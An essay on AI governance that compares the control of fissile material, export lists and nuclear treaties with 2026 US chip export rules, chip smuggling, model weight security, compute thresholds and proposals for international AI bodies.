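Launch codes and second officers restrain only a government that already has a weapon. Non-proliferation is meant to keep other states and groups from getting one. The most practical way to do this for nuclear weapons has been to control a single ingredient, and many proposals for AI are attempts to find an ingredient that could serve the same purpose.

### Why fissile material is the control point

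Most of what goes into a bomb is hard to keep from a determined state. The basic physics has been public since 1945, and explosives and electronics have many other uses. But nobody can buy bomb-grade uranium or plutonium on the open market, and making either is slow and expensive.

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A weapon typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment plants feed uranium gas through centrifuges, which spin so fast that the slightly heavier molecules move outwards, but each machine changes the mixture only a little. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb. Producing that much takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 6,000 centrifuges of the type Iran first installed, running for a year. Making plutonium instead requires a reactor and a chemical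 plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

A state needs years to build plants that make fuel for a bomb, and has to find unusual steel, pumps and electronics for them, so other governments have time to notice and react. Reactors also give off heat that satellites can detect. Centrifuge plants are easier to hide, and the public learned of Iran's plant at Natanz only in 2002, when an exile group revealed it. Even then, Iran was years away from being able to make fuel for a bomb there.

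### The suppliers' lists and the Khan network

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group use two lists of goods to control exports. One covers items made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors, centrifuges and fissile material. Since 1992, members have agreed to sell these to a state without nuclear weapons only if it accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. The other list covers goods that also have ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools and vacuum pumps. Members adopted it in 1992, after learning how many such goods Iraq had bought from Western companies for its secret programme. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its own government, which considers who the buyer is and what the item is for.

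Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse a sale, and a member should consult the one that refused before approving the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one country to buy from another. But the group decides by consensus and cannot punish a member. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from the inspection condition, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

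The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan showed how a buyer could get round such controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistani buyers then ordered parts instead of whole centrifuges, and often no list yet covered those parts. In 1978, for example, a British factory sold them inverters, which control the speed of a centrifuge's motor.

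From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. To supply Libya, they had a Malaysian factory make centrifuge parts from their drawings, then shipped the parts through Dubai, where a trading company hid the destination. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates then had strict export controls. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German ship carrying thousands of these parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

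The controls had failed to stop the trade, but Libya had still not enriched any uranium after years of buying. It had the equipment but too few people who could make it work. Iran and North Korea had more engineers and built working plants. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded to the trade by requiring every state, not just members of the suppliers' club, to control exports that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

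### Why only nine states have the bomb

Supply controls only partly explain why more states did not build the bomb. Robichaud, in Asterisk, quotes a secret 1963 study in which the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have it within a decade. Of the eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built it, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. Japan and West Germany later had their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a shortage of equipment cannot explain why they never built a weapon.

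Alliances explain those two cases better. The United States promised to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Sweden belonged to neither alliance, so its decision is better evidence for restraint. Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring the weapon may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure, and points out that all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean joined a treaty to keep their region free of nuclear weapons.

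Pressure on states to give up nuclear weapons programmes has a mixed record. Taiwan gave up its programme under pressure, but North Korea built the bomb under sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria's programme ended, while Iraq moved to a larger and more secret one.

Supply controls probably mattered most for states that wanted a weapon but lacked the industry to make one, such as Libya. They also delayed weapons programs, which gave politics time to change. Argentina and Brazil worked on enrichment under military governments and renounced nuclear weapons after civilians returned to power. If controls had delayed these countries by months instead of years, the change of government might have come too late.

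### Chips as the scarce ingredient

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. Nvidia dominates their design. According to AI Frontiers, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones. TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, to print the chips' finest patterns. A few governments can therefore keep the best chips from a buyer by acting together.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate the effect in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip does about a seventh of the work of Nvidia's B300. With fewer and weaker chips, Huawei will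 produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia that year. Somala and Bye think Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030, because its manufacturer cannot pack as many transistors onto a chip.

The gap is also visible in data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power one of China's largest AI sites could use. They put its working capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

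Neither estimate measures the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells chips around the world, Google designs its own, and Chinese developers have used many Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the American lead at three to six months until recently, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could grow to nine. Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by six or seven months in cybersecurity. Parekh attributes the small gap to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting chips abroad and training their models on the answers of American ones. In November the US government and American developers moved to block all three.

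### US chip controls in December 2026

For part of 2026, Chinese companies could buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, if the American and Chinese governments both allowed it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. China also required its own import licences. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the first deliveries came in August. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

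Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. It stopped shipping them in November. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the company did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would bring in about $600 million, so the government had a financial reason to approve the sales it was meant to regulate. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

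Renting was a simpler way to use better chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had not counted renting out computing power as an export, just as it had not counted remote use of software. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The agency's announcement (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which is unusual for a rule from the Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

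- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
- Data centres that already provided such access must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

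"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together count as a single data centre, which should stop a customer from staying under the threshold by dividing a large order among several buildings.

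The rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of some model weights as well as chips, but which the government had never enforced. The controls may tighten again. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes White House adviser Kevin Hassett as promising tighter controls if the government confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China.

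### Chip smuggling

In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. US prosecutors said the pair had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using papers that misdescribed the goods. Khan's suppliers also used false papers and shipments through third countries.

Nobody outside the trade knows its full size. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is over five times the power capacity that Cottier and Bye found for AI at the Huawei site. If the estimate is right, a great many chips have evaded the controls, although China would presumably have bought far more without the controls.

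US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes the case as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting chips to China. The inquiry has not established that Megaspeed diverted any.

A smuggled chip is more useful to its buyer than a smuggled centrifuge part was to Libya, because the chip works as soon as someone installs it and Chinese companies have plenty of engineers who know how to use it. But a developer needs thousands of chips, and newer ones will soon outperform them, so smugglers have to keep supplying more.

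### Stolen weights, copied answers and open models

Chip controls do not stop someone from stealing a finished model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes protecting the weights of advanced models as well as tracking chips. Even rival powers could share the aim of keeping chips and weights away from terrorists and small hostile states.

Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of plutonium. An inspector can discover missing plutonium by weighing the store, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to attacking the software that runs the model. They described five levels of security and thought no developer could yet reach the highest, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

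Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by capping how much data their servers send out. The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, while a typical answer takes up a few kilobytes. Servers that send customers a million 5-kilobyte answers a day need to send out only 5 gigabytes. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at that level, a thief using the same connection would need 200 days to copy a terabyte of weights. The cap would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so developers also need to limit who can touch the machines.

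Instead of stealing a model, a rival can buy access to it and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which might not look unusual on its own. A developer can block suspicious accounts and hide a model's full reasoning, but it has to show paying customers the answers. Nuclear suppliers never had this problem, because buying electricity from a reactor does not give the customer a way to make plutonium.

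A rival does not need to steal or copy a model if it is open-weight. Keeping chips from China also does little to stop others from getting capable models while Chinese companies publish theirs. The nuclear suppliers' controls had a similar weakness when a capable exporter had not agreed to their rules, but each of that exporter's sales supplied one buyer, while anyone with an internet connection can download a published model.

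Chips still limit what people can do with a downloaded model. A criminal group may need only a server or two to run one copy, but a government that wants to run a million copies at once needs many data centres. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting a state's large-scale use of AI than at keeping a dangerous ability from a small group.

### How a compute limit ages

Many rules use training compute to decide which models they cover, and such a limit goes out of date as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a model takes *C* operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer could train an equally capable model with

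*C* / *g*ᵗ

The table starts from a limit of 10²⁶ operations and compares that rate with a slower one.

| Years after the limit is set | Six times more efficient each year | Three times more efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After three years, matching the capability of the first model to reach the limit would take 216 times less compute at the faster rate and 27 times less at the slower one. The limit would still cover the largest new models but miss many others as dangerous as those it was written for.

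The same change weakens the November rule on rented chips. A Chinese customer can rent up to about 760 H100s without triggering the rule. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about 18 days to perform 4.6 × 10²³ and under five months to perform 3.7 × 10²⁴. The actual times would depend on how well the new algorithms worked on a cluster of that size.

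The training compute limit in California's law is already becoming outdated, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even some at the frontier, did not exceed it. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. According to a reply to backslashN on LessWrong, the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may still have exceeded the limit. The figures also leave out the experiments a developer runs to learn how to train a model with so little compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

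Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would cover more small developers whose models might be harmless. If the rule also relied on tests of what models can do, it would become outdated more slowly.

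### The dispute over compute controls

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for controlling compute. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and only a few companies make the best ones. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages. Governments could use compute to learn who is training advanced models, direct resources to beneficial work, and enforce rules. But Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

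Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, proposes limiting access through a bargain between states. As Hatz summarises it, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out. Atoms for Peace is also a warning, because it helped some countries towards nuclear weapons. AI can be shared more safely, because members could give other countries access to hosted models without handing over chips or weights.

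The opposing article in AI Frontiers compares nuclear non-proliferation to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The article argues that chips don't meet this condition because the present suppliers' lead is temporary and a ban gives the excluded country a strong reason to make its own. It favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

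Epoch's figures count against part of this argument, since more than a year after the article appeared, Huawei remains far behind and seems unlikely to catch up before 2030. But AI Frontiers was right that advanced chips are only one way to get a capable model. If the best open-weight models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, denying a country the newest chips will not stop it from using AI for them.

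A government could therefore adapt the nuclear suppliers' approach for the large-scale use of AI. Shared lists, notice of refused sales and common rules for rented chips would make evasion harder. The government should not use the approach to keep a particular ability from spreading, because export licences cannot recall a model with that ability once someone has published it.

### What a delay is worth, and who pays

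If controls only delay other countries, their value depends on how long the delay lasts. A country with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute, a fixed supply of chips and immediate knowledge of every new algorithm could match the leader's present models in about 22 months at the faster rate of progress, or about 35 at the slower rate. China's actual lag has been much shorter, presumably because its developers had other sources of chips and American models to learn from, and because one training run uses only part of a country's compute.

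A delay of six to nine months is long enough to repair important software or finish a safety test if someone has already organised the work, but too short for the kind of political changes that helped non-proliferation in Argentina and Brazil. The slow repairs after Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos suggest that governments should fund such work before they rely on a delay.

Exclusion also harms many people it isn't aimed at. Under the November rule, an American company can build a data centre in Malaysia without the new licence that a Malaysian company needs to buy the same chips. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Researchers and small companies in the excluded countries lose access to computers they would have used for medicine or teaching, and have no say in the decision.

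Hatz notes that critics say a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as they also say of the nuclear system. Excluded countries have less reason to help catch smugglers and more reason to buy from Huawei. Offering them cheap access to hosted models would reduce both problems, but only if they could rely on it. In June the United States cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 without notice, so a government asked to give up its own chips would want a guarantee that Washington could not revoke overnight.

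## Choosing an international body or agreement

A government that gave up its own chips in return for access to foreign models would want an agreement that no single state could cancel. Its designers have to decide who joins, what members give up or share, how they vote, who can veto decisions, and what benefits only members get.

These choices affect one another. Great powers will often let a weak body decide by majority, but they tend to demand a veto over a strong one. Giving everyone a veto makes agreement rare. Suppose each of *n* governments has a probability *q* of rejecting a draft, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

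(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each government independently has a 1% chance of objecting, twelve governments will all agree 89% of the time, but 130 will all agree only 27% of the time. Real governments often object in groups, so unanimity is usually more likely than these figures suggest. Majority voting removes the need for unanimity, but a powerful state that loses a vote may ignore the result or leave.

### Three nuclear designs

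| | Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans (1946) | International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | In effect, every state with uranium or atomic plants | About 180 states | 191 states, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
| What members give up | National ownership of all dangerous atomic work | Military use of anything the agency supplies | The bomb, if they had not tested one before 1967; helping others get it, if they had |
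| What members share | Fuel and research | Training, equipment and expertise | Peaceful nuclear technology |
| Who votes | Members of a UN authority | A board of 35 states, mostly by majority | All parties, by consensus at review conferences |
| Who can veto | Nobody, over punishment, in Baruch's version | Nobody on the board | Any party at a review conference; the five recognised nuclear states over amendments |
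| What members gain | No arms race, and atomic power | Help with reactors, medicine and farming | Their neighbours' restraint, peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament |

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was the most ambitious of these designs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, led the work, and Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting. The report concluded that "there is no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspecting national plants, because an inspector would have to work out what each plant was really for. It proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb fuel. If anyone else built such a plant, the plant itself would be proof of a violation.

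The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if it collapsed, no single country would be left with all of them. States could still run power reactors, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages, but the report did not specify when the country would stop making bombs or what would happen to its existing ones. Relying on denaturing was also risky. Other scientists criticised it within weeks, and it never worked well enough to support such a plan.

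President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch opened on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the plan in important ways. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no Security Council veto could protect them. Private companies could keep mining and refining uranium. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources.

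Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Each plan required the other side to give something up first. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention effectively blocked it.

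The IAEA began eleven years later with much less power. President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that states contribute fissile material to an international pool. The pool never became important, although the agency now owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor. The agency cannot forbid a state to build a reactor, because national regulators license reactors. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its commitments, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

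Robichaud, in Asterisk, describes the United States and the Soviet Union as tacit partners in limiting the spread of the bomb, and says serious negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty started in 1965. The treaty combined the agency's inspections with a bargain. States without the bomb promised not to acquire it and got access to peaceful nuclear technology. States with the bomb promised not to pass it on and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Inspectors would check that states without the bomb kept their promise, but the treaty set no deadline for disarmament. Any party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

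### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years from 1944 to 1951 and argue that the failure to bring nuclear weapons under international control had more than one sufficient cause. They admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

Stalin's position is the best evidence that no plan could have succeeded. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and hoped the talks would yield American technical secrets and bad publicity for the United States. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic ...". But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either, so Stalin's refusal was partly a response to that expectation.

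The American terms gave the Soviet Union good reasons to refuse. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Meanwhile, the United States would keep making bombs, and it could have used the inspectors' findings to choose targets. Wallace and others also thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because the only serious response to a great power breaking the treaty would be war, which a UN vote could not settle. These objections explain why the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan, but they don't show that it would have accepted a fairer one.

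Secrecy mostly misled the Americans, who overestimated both what they would be giving up and how long they could keep their monopoly. In January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947. General Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use what it had. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

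Domestic politics also mattered. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, which is one reason he rewrote it. The scientists who might have defended the original report spent much of the year fighting over the domestic atomic energy law.

Better diplomacy could not have removed the underlying problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans without seeming to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. They think international control could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945, there had been fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or the two sides had been equally strong. I think the inspection problem and Stalin's aims contributed more to the failure than Baruch did.

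Even if an AI agreement avoided Baruch's mistakes, for instance by having both sides reveal their data centres at the same time, both might still refuse to accept the inspectors.

### Whether agreement requires mutual vulnerability

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

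The timing fits. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, and by the mid-1960s it could certainly have destroyed American cities. In 1968 the United States still had about three times as many warheads, so the two sides did not need equal arsenals.

But the two agreements also required different things of the two countries. The United States would have given up its bombs under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union would have opened its territory. Both kept their weapons under the treaty, and the inspectors went mainly to other countries. Two leading powers can agree to keep others out whether or not they are equally vulnerable. The Soviet Union, for example, helped found the IAEA when it still had few ways of striking the United States, and joining required it to give up very little.

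Mutual vulnerability was not enough to produce the non-proliferation treaty either. The Cuban missile crisis made the danger plain in 1962, but talks stalled for years over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would include West Germany. They advanced after the United States dropped the plan. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, had also given both superpowers a new reason to stop the bomb from spreading.

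The RAND argument works better for agreements in which the leading countries limit themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missile launchers only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. For AI, this suggests that the United States and China could agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists well before they could agree to limit their own models.

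The two countries may already be vulnerable enough. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the winner of an AI race would still face nuclear retaliation for an attack, so winning would be worth less. That would help an agreement only if both governments believed it.

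### The treaty after its 2026 review conference

Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), this was the third failure in a row. Diplomats from 130 states took part, and the final draft was only eight pages long.

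The main obstacle was a sentence in the draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward for a decision, because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In an interview with Kommersant, Andrei Belousov, who led Russia's delegation, blamed the failure partly on Israeli and American actions.

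The two earlier conferences also failed over regional disputes. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. The disagreement extends beyond regional issues. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

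None of this ended the treaty. It has had no expiry date since 1995, and its obligations apply whether or not a conference agrees on a document. An AI agreement should have the same protection, so that a failed meeting leaves the existing rules in force. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm than the failure to agree on a document. A state considering inspection now has to ask whether opening its sites would protect it from attack or help an attacker find them.

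### An agency, a laboratory or a club

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023. It would cover projects above a certain level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how far a developer deployed a model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example, according to AI Frontiers. The agency OpenAI proposed would be much stronger than the IAEA, which has no comparable authority over reactors.

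Afina and Lewis think such inspections would not work on software. In 2023 they also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and warned that rushing to control AI could do harm. They prefer an approval process for releasing products, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel to gather evidence. They also suggest the International Telecommunication Union as a model. Its members regularly revise its radio rules, which would suit AI better than a treaty that is almost impossible to amend. But states follow radio rules largely because interference hurts everyone, whereas a state that ignored a limit on AI might gain from it.

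A more basic difficulty is that the developers an AI agency would most need to inspect are in the United States and China. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the IAEA's monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. Governments could adapt the IAEA's design to check countries that want access to advanced chips or models, but they should not expect it to restrain the two leading countries.

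A joint laboratory would avoid some of this by doing the most advanced work itself. Its supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The name doesn't suit a monopoly, because CERN publishes its results and lets others build particle accelerators. The idea of an international monopoly comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea deserves another look because a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on every state. A body that pooled enough resources might discourage rivals by staying far ahead of them.

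The main objection to giving an international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI is that states would have to trust it with enormous power and accept some loss of sovereignty. American companies would also have to hand over their best models or stop competing with the laboratory. The Acheson-Lilienthal safeguard of spreading plants among countries would work differently for AI, because a government that hosted one of the laboratory's data centres might secretly copy the model's weights, whereas one that seized a uranium plant would get only that plant, and everyone would know. For now, the conditions for a monopoly are not met, because the states and companies in the lead have no reason to give it up.

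A club of chip-producing states, like the one in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, needs far fewer signatures. It could begin without China, which would make it easier to start but also raises the main objection, that outsiders would see it as an attempt to hold them back. Members would also be tempted to sell chips to outsiders. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the West's Cold War export control group was replaced by a weaker arrangement after the Soviet threat ended. Some contributors to the Perry World House collection would instead organise an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications.

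### Limits on the leaders

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version of non-proliferation "NPT+". Under it, a few states develop the technology and keep it from others, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else, possibly with access to hosted models. The paper calls this the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for a powerful military technology. Great powers find it easier to accept because it protects their lead. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

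NPT+ would do little about dangers that the leaders themselves create. It would work best if the reward for taking further risks eventually shrinks. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each be sure of retaliating, another warhead added little, so they could agree on reductions. If each more capable AI model continues to bring a large military or commercial advantage, a small group of leaders could still race towards disaster. Developers replaced their best models within months in 2026, which suggests they do not expect the rewards to run out soon.

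The alternative is for the leaders to accept limits that others can check. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on developing an important military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and its main signatories had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences once the technology began to look useful. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to a counterexample because it capped the leading navies' battleships, but they could still build cruisers and submarines. This record makes such limits on AI unlikely but not impossible, since governments have faced few comparable choices.

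An understanding between the United States and China would need only two signatures and no voting rules. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for a détente based on AI arms control and compares today's AI race with the years around the Cuban missile crisis. Ferguson thinks less competition between the two countries would also reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly.

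The obstacle to a two-country deal is that a government confident of winning has little reason to slow down. In May 2026, Trump postponed even a voluntary review of new models at home. He said the United States was leading China and added, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to favour limits on a race when they don't know who will win, and to prefer rules that keep others out as they become surer of winning. A two-country deal would also leave out developers in other countries, although few of them are near the frontier.

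The most restrictive proposal is a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement did not set out a treaty, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how states might enforce something similar. States would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, register advanced chips, limit how many chips factories could make, and build restrictions into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that some of the hardware isn't ready.

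A compute limit would also become outdated faster than states usually negotiate treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years from the start of serious talks to its entry into force in 1970. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 1.3 × 10²¹ five years later, or 7,776 times fewer. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel to keep lowering the limit, based on tests of what models can do with less compute. States would have to let the panel change their obligations without a new treaty, and the leading powers might want a veto over those changes.

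The proposals differ a good deal in how much they would settle about deployment:

| Proposal | What it would decide about deployment |
|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | In Altman's version, how widely a developer may deploy a powerful model; on the real IAEA's powers, nothing |
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | Release, access and use of the most capable models |
| Club of chip-producing states | Which countries get chips; each member would regulate releases itself |
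| NPT+ | What access outsiders get, and some norms of use among the leaders |
| US-China understanding | Only the uses that both governments rule out |
| Ban on superintelligence | That nobody may build or deploy it; nothing about weaker models |

### What exists in December 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who regularly report on the evidence but don't prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss how to govern AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can stop or approve a release. The panel resembles the climate body that Afina and Lewis wanted as a model for AI, and it could eventually give governments a shared account of the danger.

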